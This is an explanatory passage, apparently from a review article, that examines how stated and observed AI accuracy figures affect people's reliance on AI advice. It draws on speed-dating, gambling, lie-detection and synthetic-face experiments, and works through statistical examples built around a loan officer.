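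Observed accuracy varied over a wider range than stated accuracy (40 points against 30), but this explains only a little of its larger effect. Dividing each effect by its range gives a *d* of about 0.19 for every 10 points of observed accuracy and 0.06 for every 10 points of stated accuracy, which reduces the advantage of observed accuracy from fourfold to threefold. This calculation assumes that each extra point counts equally, which is doubtful, since reliance had jumped somewhere between 70% and 90% when people had only the stated accuracy.

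A more careful comparison gives a similar answer. Rechkemmer and Yin's workers were right on 53.6% of the first 20 tasks on average. When someone with that score disagrees with the model, the chance that the model is right rises by 32 points (from 57% to 89%) as the model's accuracy goes from 60% to 90%, the range of the stated figures. It rises by 43 points (from 51% to 94%) as accuracy goes from 55% to 95%, the range of the observed figures. If workers had taken both figures equally seriously, observed accuracy should have had about a third more effect than stated accuracy, but it had three or four times as much.

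Memory does not explain the difference either. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, workers saw the observed figure once, while the stated figure reappeared with every prediction. Rechkemmer and Yin showed both figures with every prediction in the second half. But the observed figure was still newer. Workers had already had 20 tasks to react to the stated figure, and people may pay more attention to a number they have just learned.

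The observed figure was also measured on the couples the worker had been judging, while the stated one came from a data set she had never seen. That is a fair reason to give the observed figure some extra weight, although 20 tasks are a small sample.

The hardest difference to dismiss is that the model's observed score appeared beside the worker's own. Every worker saw her own score, so that score alone cannot explain why those who saw 95% for the model switched more than those who saw 55%. But showing both scores for the same 20 tasks on one screen encourages workers to compare them. A worker who reads "you 50%, model 95%" learns that she did no better than guessing and that the model did much better. She could also have compared her 50% with the stated accuracy, but nothing on the screen prompted her to.

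Neither study had a group that saw the model's score without their own, or a group that saw their own score beside the model's stated accuracy. The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that a summary of the user's and the model's results on the same tasks influences people more than a stated figure does. A designer who can offer only a stated figure might get some of the same benefit by testing users first and showing them their own score next to it.

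The two studies are also not fully independent, because Ming Yin worked on both and both used the same speed-dating data and American workers from Mechanical Turk. People do little better than chance on this task, so nearly everyone could benefit from a decent model. Among people who are good at a task, a score of 80% might have the opposite effect.

Workers in both studies only read about the model's results, and seeing them answer by answer may have a different effect. In Chen and colleagues' study of phishing warnings, feedback brought people's trust closer to the system's actual reliability, in both their behaviour and their self-reports. Describing the reliability raised only the trust they reported. But in the speed-dating experiments, a described accuracy did change behaviour. Descriptions may matter less for phishing because people can look for warning signs in the email themselves.

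### False figures over several days

The median worker finished Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment in about 17 minutes. People who use a system for days have more chance to discover that its stated accuracy is wrong. Barg-Walkow and Rogers tested this in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, with an automated aid that was 75% reliable. Participants worked on two tasks at once and had read that the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. One experiment lasted two days and the other four.

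At the start, participants expected whatever reliability they had read. After the first day, the estimates of those who had read 90% no longer differed from the true figure, but those who had read 60% kept underestimating the aid's reliability until the end of each experiment, even after four days of working with it.

Their behaviour hardly reflected these beliefs. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences between the groups in how much they used the aid, and use generally stayed level or grew with experience. People can apparently keep thinking a system is mediocre while relying on it as much as everyone else.

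Experience also weakened the influence of an inflated figure in the speed-dating study, but workers' behaviour there still varied with the label after they had seen good results. Barg-Walkow and Rogers's false figures were only 15 points too high or too low, and their participants had days to get used to the aid, so any effect on use could have been too small to find or could have faded. Their experiments also didn't test anything close to the 35-point shortfall that seems to have eliminated the speed-dating model's advantage. It would therefore be rash to infer that designers can safely exaggerate accuracy. Understating a system's accuracy also did harm, at least to what people believed about it.

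### Newer experiments

Some recent work partly supports this, though it doesn't repeat the original design. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements about accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true, and an AI gave its own verdicts. People followed the AI more when it was 89% accurate than when it was 54% accurate. But its stated accuracy and actual accuracy changed together, so the experiment cannot show which one people responded to.

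At the end of the task, Loconte and colleagues asked participants to pick out the AI's accuracy from six options, and excluded 52 of their 493 recruits for getting it wrong. People cannot use a stated figure if they have forgotten it or never took it in. The speed-dating studies reduced this problem by repeating the figure with every prediction. Many real products do not do this, so the studies may overstate the effect of stating the figure once in the instructions.

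Chatbots argue for their answers, while a dating model only gives a "yes" or "no". According to Jones and colleagues, earlier studies of how chatbots persuade people had not systematically varied the AI's stated or observed accuracy. In their experiments, participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to side with a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. This 46-point gap is about twice the gap that observed accuracy produced in Rechkemmer and Yin's study, but the chatbots also differed more in accuracy, at 100% versus 0%.

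Reliance also moved in different directions in the two studies. The speed-dating workers began cautiously. Those without a label switched in only about 30% of disagreements, so reliance could rise a lot when the score was encouraging. Participants in the chatbot study tended to rely heavily on the advice from the start. A good record increased their reliance little, and it fell only when they saw evidence that the chatbot was wrong.

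## How much should a short run of observed results count against a stated figure?

The speed-dating workers gave far more weight to a model's score on 20 recent tasks than to its stated accuracy. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much they could learn from 20 results, and on how closely the cases behind the stated figure resembled their own. The loan officer whose model has a stated accuracy of 90% but was right on only 11 of her last 20 applications has to consider both questions.

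### What twenty results can show

Suppose first that the model was right on 16 of the 20 applications, a score of 80%. Its true accuracy could be some way above or below that, because a few lucky or unlucky cases can shift such a small sample. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the score. To find it, take any candidate accuracy *p* and work out how far a score on *n* cases typically strays from it:

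standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Workers in the first speed-dating experiment saw 80% accuracy over 20 cases. A candidate for the true accuracy belongs in the interval if this observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. For a candidate of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20), or 6.7 percentage points. Scores down to about 77% are therefore consistent with 90%, so it stays in. For a candidate of 95%, the limit is about 85%, so 95% drops out. Testing every candidate this way gives an interval from about 58% to 92%. By this standard, the observed 80% contradicted only the 95% label.

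The stated figure is much more precise than a short run of observed results. If a model got 450 of 500 test cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 87% to 92%. Precision grows slowly with the number of cases, and a user would need roughly 140 results to estimate an accuracy near 90% to within 5 points.

Short runs also overstate a good AI's accuracy more often than they understate it. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) works through a gambling example in which 1,000 people each draw 20 times, with a 10% chance of a rare event on each draw. The same figures apply to 1,000 users who each check 20 answers from a 90% accurate AI. Of those users, 285 will see the expected score of 90%, 392 will see 95% or 100%, and 323 will see 85% or less. About 133 of those 323 will see 80% or less, and may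 wrongly conclude that the stated 90% was an exaggeration.

If the model scores 11 out of 20, bad luck is a poor explanation, because a model that is truly 90% accurate does that badly only about 6 times in 100,000. More likely, the officer's applications differ from the test cases. Perhaps her branch serves many self-employed people and the test data contained few of them. She has good reason to reject the 90% figure, but 20 results are too few to establish precisely how accurate the model is on her own cases, since the interval around 55% runs from 34% to 74%.

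Even four results can be informative if they are bad enough. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues that included feedback, participants saw a chatbot get four questions right or four wrong before they decided on the last question. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong four times in a row. One that is right only half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of being right four times in a row. Someone who expects a good chatbot therefore learns a lot from four failures and little from four successes, which may be why a good record raised reliance so little in that study.

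### Combining the two figures

The officer can combine the 90% and 55% figures using Bayesian statistics, which treats what she believed beforehand as if it were a set of results she had already seen. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes the usual version for right-or-wrong results, the Beta–Binomial model. In this model, the more imagined past results a belief counts as, the less new results change it.

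Here the earlier results are real, so the simplest approach is to pool everything:

estimate = (test cases right + own cases right) ÷ (all test cases + all own cases)

This gives (450 + 11) ÷ (500 + 20) = 461 ÷ 520, or 88.7%. The officer's bad run lowers the estimate by just over one percentage point.

Full pooling counts each test case as being as informative as one of her own, which she may doubt. If she thinks all 500 test cases together are only as informative about her applicants as 20 of her own cases, she should count them as 18 right out of 20. The estimate becomes (18 + 11) ÷ (20 + 20), or 72.5%.

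| Number of her own cases that the 500 test cases are worth | Estimate after 11 right of 20 | Estimate after 16 right of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| 20 | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| 0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |

Two people who agree on all the results could still end up more than 30 points apart if they disagree about how closely the test cases resemble the officer's own. After a moderate result such as 16 out of 20, that disagreement matters much less.

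The weight given to the test evidence may also affect the officer's beliefs more than her decisions, since with nothing else to go on, she only needs to know whether the model is more accurate than she is. If she is right 65% of the time on her own, the pooled estimate exceeds 65% as long as the test evidence counts for more than 8 of her own cases. She should then defer to the model whether its accuracy is 72.5% or 88.7%.

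The officer's own results are evidence about how much weight to give the test cases. Suppose she thinks either that her cases are like the test cases and the model is 90% accurate on them, or that they are different and any accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the cases are alike, the chance of exactly 11 right out of 20 is about 5 in 100,000. If they differ, all 21 possible scores are equally likely, so the chance is 1 in 21. The result is therefore about 900 times as likely if the cases differ. If she was 95% sure beforehand that the cases were alike (odds of 19 to 1), she should now be only about 2% sure.

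A score of 16 out of 20, by contrast, is slight evidence that the cases are alike. Its chance is 9.0% if they are alike and 4.8% if they differ, so her confidence that they are alike should rise from 95% to 97%. Treating every accuracy as equally likely is a crude assumption, but a more careful one would hardly change a ratio of 900. So it is reasonable to keep relying on the stated figure after a mildly disappointing run and to largely abandon it after a terrible one. Always giving the stated figure the weight of 500 cases would also be a mistake.

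### Overreaction or a preference for relevant cases?

The workers' behaviour in the speed-dating studies fits two interpretations. One is that people read too much into small samples, so the workers treated a score on 20 tasks as the model's real accuracy, although most of them would have seen a noticeably different score on another 20. The other is that people sensibly prefer evidence about the cases they are dealing with, as a British doctor might trust experience with local patients over published risks from American ones. *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which risk assessments based on American research did not match the experience of doctors at one British hospital.

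Yin and colleagues think it is probably desirable for people to give weight to their own observations when the test data differ substantially from real use, but they also worry that people will abandon an accurate model after a bad start. In their second experiment, the model scored 55% on the first 20 tasks and again on the next 20, so workers who stopped believing a 90% label were right. In the third experiment, the model scored 55% at first but later scored 80%, so the early score understated its later accuracy.

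Some evidence counts against the more flattering interpretation. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward in which people chose between models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. They generally paid attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less often to whether the training data were relevant. If people overlook relevance even when it is listed, they may not be thinking about it when they discount a stated figure.

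Biswas and colleagues found that users adjusted their beliefs about an AI's accuracy only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires, so people do not always overreact to new results. Overreaction may depend on whether users see results one by one or as a striking percentage on a screen.

The speed-dating experiments could not distinguish between the two interpretations. Workers read that the researchers had tested the model on "a large data set" of speed daters, but not that it contained 500 people, so they could not have pooled the results properly. A better test would show everyone the same 11 out of 20 but vary whether they read that the stated figure came from 50 cases or 5,000, and whether they read that it came from people like the ones they were judging. If users care about relevance, the second detail should change how often they follow the model, whereas neither detail should change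 this if they simply react to the latest number.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

Psychologists have studied a similar question with gambles for over 20 years. Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices, such as 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. Half read the probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each one as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice for real money.

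Among those who read the description, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had tried the buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. People who read about a rare outcome acted as if it were more likely than it was, while people who learned from experience acted as if it were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. The pattern among people who read descriptions matches prospect theory, a psychological theory of risky choice published in 1979.

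Part of the explanation is that small samples often underrepresent rare outcomes. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times before choosing, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Later observations also influenced the students more than earlier ones. The results of the second half of a student's presses correctly predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

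Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined data from more than 6,000 people and found a smaller gap, averaging 9.7 points. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, as in the example above, and nearly zero when both were gambles. The influence of recent draws was also less consistent than the first study suggested. Of 21 studies that looked for it, 10 found it, nine did not, and two found that early draws mattered more.

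Wulff and colleagues identify reliance on small samples as the largest cause of the gap. In about a third of cases, people stopped sampling before they had seen every possible outcome. But some of the gap remains when people's samples match the true probabilities, so something else must contribute to it.

### When people have both

A user who has read an accuracy figure and then receives feedback has both a description and experience. In *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008) had participants choose repeatedly between fully described gambles. Those who also saw the outcome of each choice gave small probabilities less weight than those who did not. Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) concluded in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description* that people neglect the description altogether once they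 have feedback. Models that learned only from the outcomes could account for people's choices.

If this applied to AI advice, a stated figure would become useless as soon as feedback arrived. But Weiss-Cohen and colleagues point out that the description and the outcomes in Lejarraga and Gonzalez's experiment contained the same information, so people would have made much the same choices whether or not they used the description.

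Weiss-Cohen and colleagues therefore made the stated odds conflict with the observed results. In their first experiment, people chose 100 times between 2 points for certain and a gamble that paid 5 points or nothing, and saw what both options paid after every choice. Some people saw a false label for the gamble's chance of paying out. When the gamble paid out 80% of the time but was labelled 20%, they chose it in 80% of their last 20 choices, compared with 90% for people who saw no label. When it paid out 20% of the time but was labelled 80%, they chose it in 31% of those choices, compared with 16% without a label. The false labels still influenced people after 80 rounds of feedback, even though they had been told to judge each option by what it actually paid.

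Another of their experiments showed that more extreme claims are not more persuasive. In every case, the gamble paid out half the time and had the same expected payoff as the safe option.

| Label on the gamble | Share choosing the gamble in the last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% (true) | 48% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 99% | 52% |

A label of 25% put people off more than a label of 1%, presumably because a few wins were enough to show them that 1% was wrong. The drop from 57% to 52% at the other end could be chance. In the earlier calculation, too, a mild mismatch left the stated figure mostly credible, while a severe one discredited it.

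Weiss-Cohen and colleagues also fitted a model of how people combine the two sources:

value of an option = *w* × value according to the label + (1 − *w*) × value according to experience

In the best-fitting version, the weight *w* is the probability that the label is true, given the outcomes so far. It started at 1 and settled between 0.15 and 0.30 when the label was false. In a simpler version with a constant weight, *w* was 0.23. An officer who gave that weight to a stated 90% and the rest to an observed 55% would estimate the model's accuracy at 63%. She would in effect be giving 500 test cases the same weight as about six of her own. Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating results imply a similar split, since ten points of stated accuracy had about a third of the effect of ten points of observed accuracy. The match may be a coincidence, because the tasks and measures are so different.

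Feedback can also change behaviour before people have learned from it. Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, ran seven experiments with 540 people and fully described gambles. People took more risks when they were going to see the outcomes, but did not choose the better option more often. When they knew in advance that feedback was coming, they took more risks from the first choice. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute the effect to curiosity when people saw only the outcome of their own choice, and to fear of regret when they also saw what they had missed. A study that compares AI users with and without feedback should therefore check their first decisions before attributing the whole difference to learning.

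### What carries over to AI advice

Workers in the speed-dating studies read both the stated and the observed accuracy as figures, so the description–experience gap does not explain why observed accuracy had the larger effect. A score of "16 out of 20" on a screen counts every result equally, so someone who reads it cannot have forgotten the early mistakes or given too much weight to the latest ones. But the sample is small, so the observed figure can still be far from the true accuracy.

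A few gambling studies come close to comparing a summary screen with full feedback. Some people drew their own samples, and others read a summary of exactly what those people had drawn. Wulff and colleagues list two such studies, with gaps of 4.8 and 10 percentage points between the two groups' choices. Both groups had the same information, so how they received it seems to matter somewhat. These figures may be too low, because some summaries made the choice trivial. For example, if someone had never seen a gamble pay out, the matching summary offered a choice between nothing for certain and 3 points for certain.

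The gap could be smaller still for AI advice. A user who disagrees with an AI usually chooses between two uncertain answers, her own and the AI's, and the gap nearly disappeared when both options were gambles. The gap might be larger for someone who feels certain of her own answer. No gambling experiment can settle this, because a gamble pays out with a fixed probability regardless of the player's skill, while a user of an AI can also judge each case herself.

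A gamble's label and its outcomes describe the same button, so if they differ by more than chance allows, the label is wrong. But an AI's stated and observed accuracy can differ and both be correct, because they describe different cases. A loan officer who sees an AI get 11 out of 20 right needs to know whose applications the 90% came from. Yin and colleagues suggest giving users a summary of the data used to train and test a model, so that they can judge where its stated accuracy is likely to hold.

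## Does accuracy information improve decisions or only increase agreement with the AI?

When a loan officer switches from her own judgment to the model's, her decision gets better if the model was right and worse if she was. An accuracy figure that makes her switch more often therefore improves her decisions overall only if more of the extra switches correct a mistake than introduce one.

### Switching when the AI is right and when it is wrong

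Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, a model is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they can expect these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 48 | 12 |
| User wrong | 32 | 8 |

They agree on 56 questions, and she keeps her answer on those. They disagree on the other 44, where the model is right 32 times and she is right 12 times. Let *s*₁ be the share of the 32 on which she switches to the model's answer, and *s*₀ the share of the 12 on which she does so. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures people's use of AI advice with the same pair of rates. Her final accuracy is

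0.48 + 0.32 × *s*₁ + 0.12 × (1 − *s*₀)

| What she does when they disagree | *s*₁ | *s*₀ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Switches half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Switches only when the model is right | 100% | 0% | 92% |

If she switches equally often whether the model is right or wrong, each 10-point increase in switching raises her accuracy by 2 points. In the first speed-dating experiment, a high accuracy label raised switching from about 30% to 44%. The same increase would raise this user's accuracy by just under 3 points, but would lower it by 1.4 points if the model were right only 50% of the time.

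Knowing that the model is 80% accurate gives her a reason to switch to its answer more often, which moves her accuracy from 60% towards 80%. To get beyond 80%, she has to keep some of her own answers and be right in more than half of the disagreements where she does so. She is right in only 27% of all disagreements (12 of 44), so she would have to identify the ones where she is more likely to be right than the model, which she cannot do from its overall accuracy.

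Her own knowledge might help her decide when to keep her answer. The earlier formula for disagreements also works for a single question, using her chance of being right on that question instead of her overall accuracy. It implies that she should keep her answer only when she is more than 80% sure of it. The stated accuracy therefore gives her a threshold, but this helps only if she is right about as often as she thinks.

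### Separating how often people follow from how well they choose

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out which levels of accuracy are possible for a given agreement fraction, which they call adherence. Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions and a user follows it on 7. If she follows exactly the correct answers and overrides the rest, she scores 10. If all three of her overrides replace correct answers, she scores 4. If she cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones, her expected accuracy is

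*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)

where *A* is her agreement fraction and *p* is the AI's accuracy. Here that is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. For any AI that is right more than half the time, this number rises with *A*. An accuracy label can therefore improve people's results without making them any better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

By the same reasoning, a user can outscore a good AI only if she rarely overrides it. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 questions and she overrides it on 21, at most 10 of her overrides can correct a mistake, and at least 11 must replace a correct answer with a wrong one. She cannot beat the AI unless she agrees with it more than 80% of the time. In short tests, though, people can beat an AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who follows a 70% accurate AI on 7 of 10 questions, chosen at random, has an 18% chance of outscoring it.

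They also score the quality of people's reliance from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst accuracy possible given how often they agree with the AI and 1 is the best. Following the AI on randomly chosen tasks does not always score 0.5. In the example above, it gives 58% accuracy in a possible range of 40% to 100%, which is a score of 0.3. Schoeffer and colleagues apply their measure to a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, in which people agreed with a 67% accurate AI on 86% of tasks and scored 0.29. Random following would have scored about 0.33, so these people showed no ability to choose which answers to override.

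Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, under which following a wrong answer is always a mistake. A user who knows only that the model is more accurate than she is should switch to the model's answer whenever they disagree, even though this will turn 12 of her correct answers into wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis accept that following an accurate system on everything can raise performance, but they call this compliance rather than appropriate reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues assess whether the user chose sensibly given what she knew, while Raees and Papangelis assess whether she could tell good advice from bad.

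Guo and colleagues compare real users with an ideal decision-maker who uses the same information perfectly. Their baseline is the accuracy of always following the better source, 80% in the example. Their benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's accuracy, the best anyone could reach by judging case by case. Suppose 11 of the 44 disagreements concern a subject the user knows well, and she is right on 9 of them. On the other 33, the model is right 30 times. The ideal decision-maker keeps the user's answer on the 11 and switches to the model's on the 33. Adding the 48 cases where both are right gives 48 + 9 + 30 = 87 correct. No one could reach the 92% in the earlier table, because nothing visible distinguishes the remaining cases.

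A user who switches in 22 disagreements at random gets 70 right, 17 fewer than the ideal. If she had switched 22 times but only on subjects she did not know well, she would have got 78. She therefore loses 9 points by switching too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 8 by switching in the wrong places, which they call discrimination loss. (They then divide both by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 7 points.)

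A single accuracy figure mainly reduces reliance loss, the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely, which is not always the main problem. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as good as they were. People followed the AI slightly too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

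Another of their reanalyses seems to favour accuracy figures. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, people who saw the AI's accuracy had less discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. Guo and colleagues think the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. That could have happened if people used the figure to overrule only their weaker hunches. But the comparison cannot rule out that the heatmaps instead persuaded people in the wrong cases. The AI was also so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, and Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to studying what people can add to an AI.

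### Disclosing the accuracy of a lie detector

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) shows what disclosing an AI's accuracy can do when the AI is bad at detecting lies. The experiment used transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Each of 545 people read five transcripts and guessed who was genuine, then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five.

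About half the participants learned this number before making their final choices. It was better information than a figure from held-out data because it covered the cases they were judging, but they could not tell from it which of the AI's guesses were right.

| AI's accuracy | Did people know it? | Accuracy of first guesses | Share of all transcripts on which people switched | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
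| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

Disclosure reduced switching when the AI was 20% or 40% accurate, and made no detectable difference when it was 60% accurate. People's expectations may explain this. Those who did not know the AI's accuracy estimated on average that it had got about three of the five right, whichever version they had used, and separate groups who made their estimates before seeing any of its guesses gave similar answers. The 20% and 40% figures were therefore below what people expected, while the 60% figure was in line with it. This fits the earlier suggestion that an accuracy figure can raise or lower reliance depending on what people expect, although no one in this experiment saw a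 figure well above their expectations.

Knowing the AI's accuracy helped most clearly when the AI was worst. Using the 20% accurate AI lowered people's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points from their first guesses if they did not know how accurate it was, and by almost nothing if they did. With the 40% accurate AI, uninformed people's accuracy fell 2.2 points and informed people's rose 2.2 points, but both changes could be due to chance.

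With the best AI, people's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points whether or not they knew how accurate the AI was. But those who knew still reached only 46%, and they would have reached 60% by accepting all its guesses. Overconfidence is a likely reason. On average, they thought their own guesses had about a 60% chance of being right, but only 36% were. If 60% of their guesses had been right, they would have had no general reason to switch to those of an AI that was also 60% accurate. He and colleagues had suspected similar overconfidence when their analogies did not help.

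### A 90% accurate AI and 65% accurate people

The shortfall was larger in an experiment on recognising computer-generated faces. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge 18 faces alone and another 18 with an AI's verdict of "real" or "fake". Some people also saw a sentence above each face stating the AI's accuracy, sometimes falsely. Each group that saw such a sentence had 50 people. For the 90% accurate AI, the researchers made up verdicts with that accuracy instead of using a real model.

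| AI's actual accuracy | Accuracy people read | Agreement with the AI | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% (false) | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | None | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 60% (false) | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 65.2% |

Without help, people were right about 56% of the time. When they used a 90% accurate AI and were told its true accuracy, they were right 65% of the time. They would have been right 90% of the time if they had copied the AI's verdict in every case.

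The truthful label raised accuracy by about 2 points compared with no label. Since there were only two possible answers, the equations of Schoeffer and colleagues can show where the gain came from. The share of tasks on which people followed a correct verdict is

(agreement + people's accuracy + AI's accuracy − 1) ÷ 2

People who read the true accuracy figure followed a correct AI verdict on about 60% of all tasks, calculated as (0.654 + 0.652 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 2. Since the AI was right on 90% of tasks, they followed about 67% of its correct verdicts and about 51% of its wrong ones. People who saw no figure followed about 64% and 48%, so the figure seems to have raised both rates by about 3 points. People agreed with the AI more and got slightly better results because it was usually right, but there is no sign that they became better at noticing its errors.

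Even this small gain is uncertain. Individual scores typically differed from their group's average by 11 or 12 points, so a 2-point gap between groups of 50 could easily be due to chance. Boyd and colleagues conclude that information about accuracy increases trust and improves performance, but the differences in their experiment are too small to establish either. With the 60% accurate AI, people who read the true figure did slightly worse than those who read no figure.

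Boyd and colleagues also infer that people can sense an AI's quality without being told, because people agreed with 63% of the verdicts from an AI that was 90% accurate but only 48% of those from an AI that was 10% accurate. Most of this gap would appear even if people ignored both AIs, because someone who is right 56% of the time would agree by chance with the more accurate AI on about 55% of faces and with the less accurate one on about 45%.

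People also did worse than a more recent AI. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw its answers. Everyone read the 76% figure, so we can't tell from this experiment what effect it had. But even though participants knew the AI's past accuracy and did much worse themselves, they still rejected many of its answers. They were less likely to adopt a conflicting answer when they felt sure of their own.

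### Following a model as often as it is right

A user who learns that a model is 80% accurate still does not know which answers are wrong. If she decides to follow it 80% of the time to match its accuracy, each override chosen at random from their disagreements is more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one, because the model is right in 73% of disagreements in the example (32 of 44).

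She already agrees with the model on 56 of 100 questions. To agree on 80, she has to switch her answer on 24 of the 44 where they disagree. If she picks those 24 at random, she gets about 71% of the questions right, compared with 80% if she always switches. Someone with no knowledge of the subject does worse. Schoeffer and colleagues' formula gives 58% accuracy for following a 70% accurate AI on a random 70% of questions, and 82% for following a 90% accurate AI on a random 90%. Psychologists call this habit of following a source only as often as it is right probability matching.

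Aiming to agree with an AI as often as it is right makes sense only for someone who can recognise its mistakes. Someone who answers every question correctly will agree with an 80% accurate AI on exactly 80% of questions, so Schoeffer and colleagues call that the optimal level of agreement. But moving closer to this level can make decisions worse. In data they took from a 2022 study by Tejeda and colleagues, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice came closer to the optimal level of 59% than people who saw the advice immediately, but they were less accurate.

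In these experiments, groups did not follow the AI at a rate equal to its stated accuracy. Lai and Tan's participants followed only slightly fewer predictions when told the AI was 50% accurate than when told it was 87% accurate. In the face experiment, people who saw a stated accuracy of 90% agreed with only 65% of verdicts. Some individuals may still have matched their rate of agreement to the stated accuracy, but group averages would hide this.

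Deciding whether to accept advice also takes time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) describes a user who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. She considers every piece of advice and accepts it half the time. When she rejects it, she has less time left to solve the problem herself, and her accuracy falls to 40%. Overall she is right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% of the time, which is worse than the 60% she achieves without the aid. The 40% is an assumption, but a loan officer with a queue of applications could lose accuracy in a similar way.

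If a person always follows the more accurate source, she has nothing to do when the AI is better. Organisations that keep a person in charge of the final decision usually hope she will catch some of the AI's errors, and to do that she needs to know more than which source is more accurate.

### Information that differs from case to case

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that people need cues that vary between cases, because the same kind of output every time gives them no basis for deciding which answers to follow and which to override. But a varying cue can also mislead. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some of them also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the AI more, even though it was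 set up to be right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Seeing the two conclusions conflict did not change people's decisions.

Explanations can also increase agreement with an AI without making decisions much more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on predictions more when they saw explanations written by a language model, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy hardly changed.

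Cohen and colleagues found one case where explanations helped. They gave 80 people law school admission questions and an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answers followed 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. Their overall accuracy was 48.5%, so they would have done better by always copying the AI. People who also read its explanations followed 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, for an overall accuracy of 72.5%, well above the AI's own. On visual puzzles, similar explanations gave no detectable benefit over the answers alone.

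A written argument about a logic question may help because the reader can check its steps against the question. A loan officer cannot check a prediction that an applicant will default next year in this way, so a record of where the model tends to fail might help her more.

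## Do track records broken down by type of task work better than one overall figure?

Suppose that three-quarters of a loan officer's applicants are salaried and the rest are self-employed. A model predicts repayment correctly for 95% of the common, salaried cases but only 55% of the rarer, self-employed ones, so its overall accuracy is 85%. The officer alone is right 70% of the time with either kind of applicant. If she knows only the overall figure, she should always follow the model, and she will be right 85% of the time. If she knows both figures, she can follow it for salaried applicants and use her own judgment for the others:

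0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 70% = 88.75%

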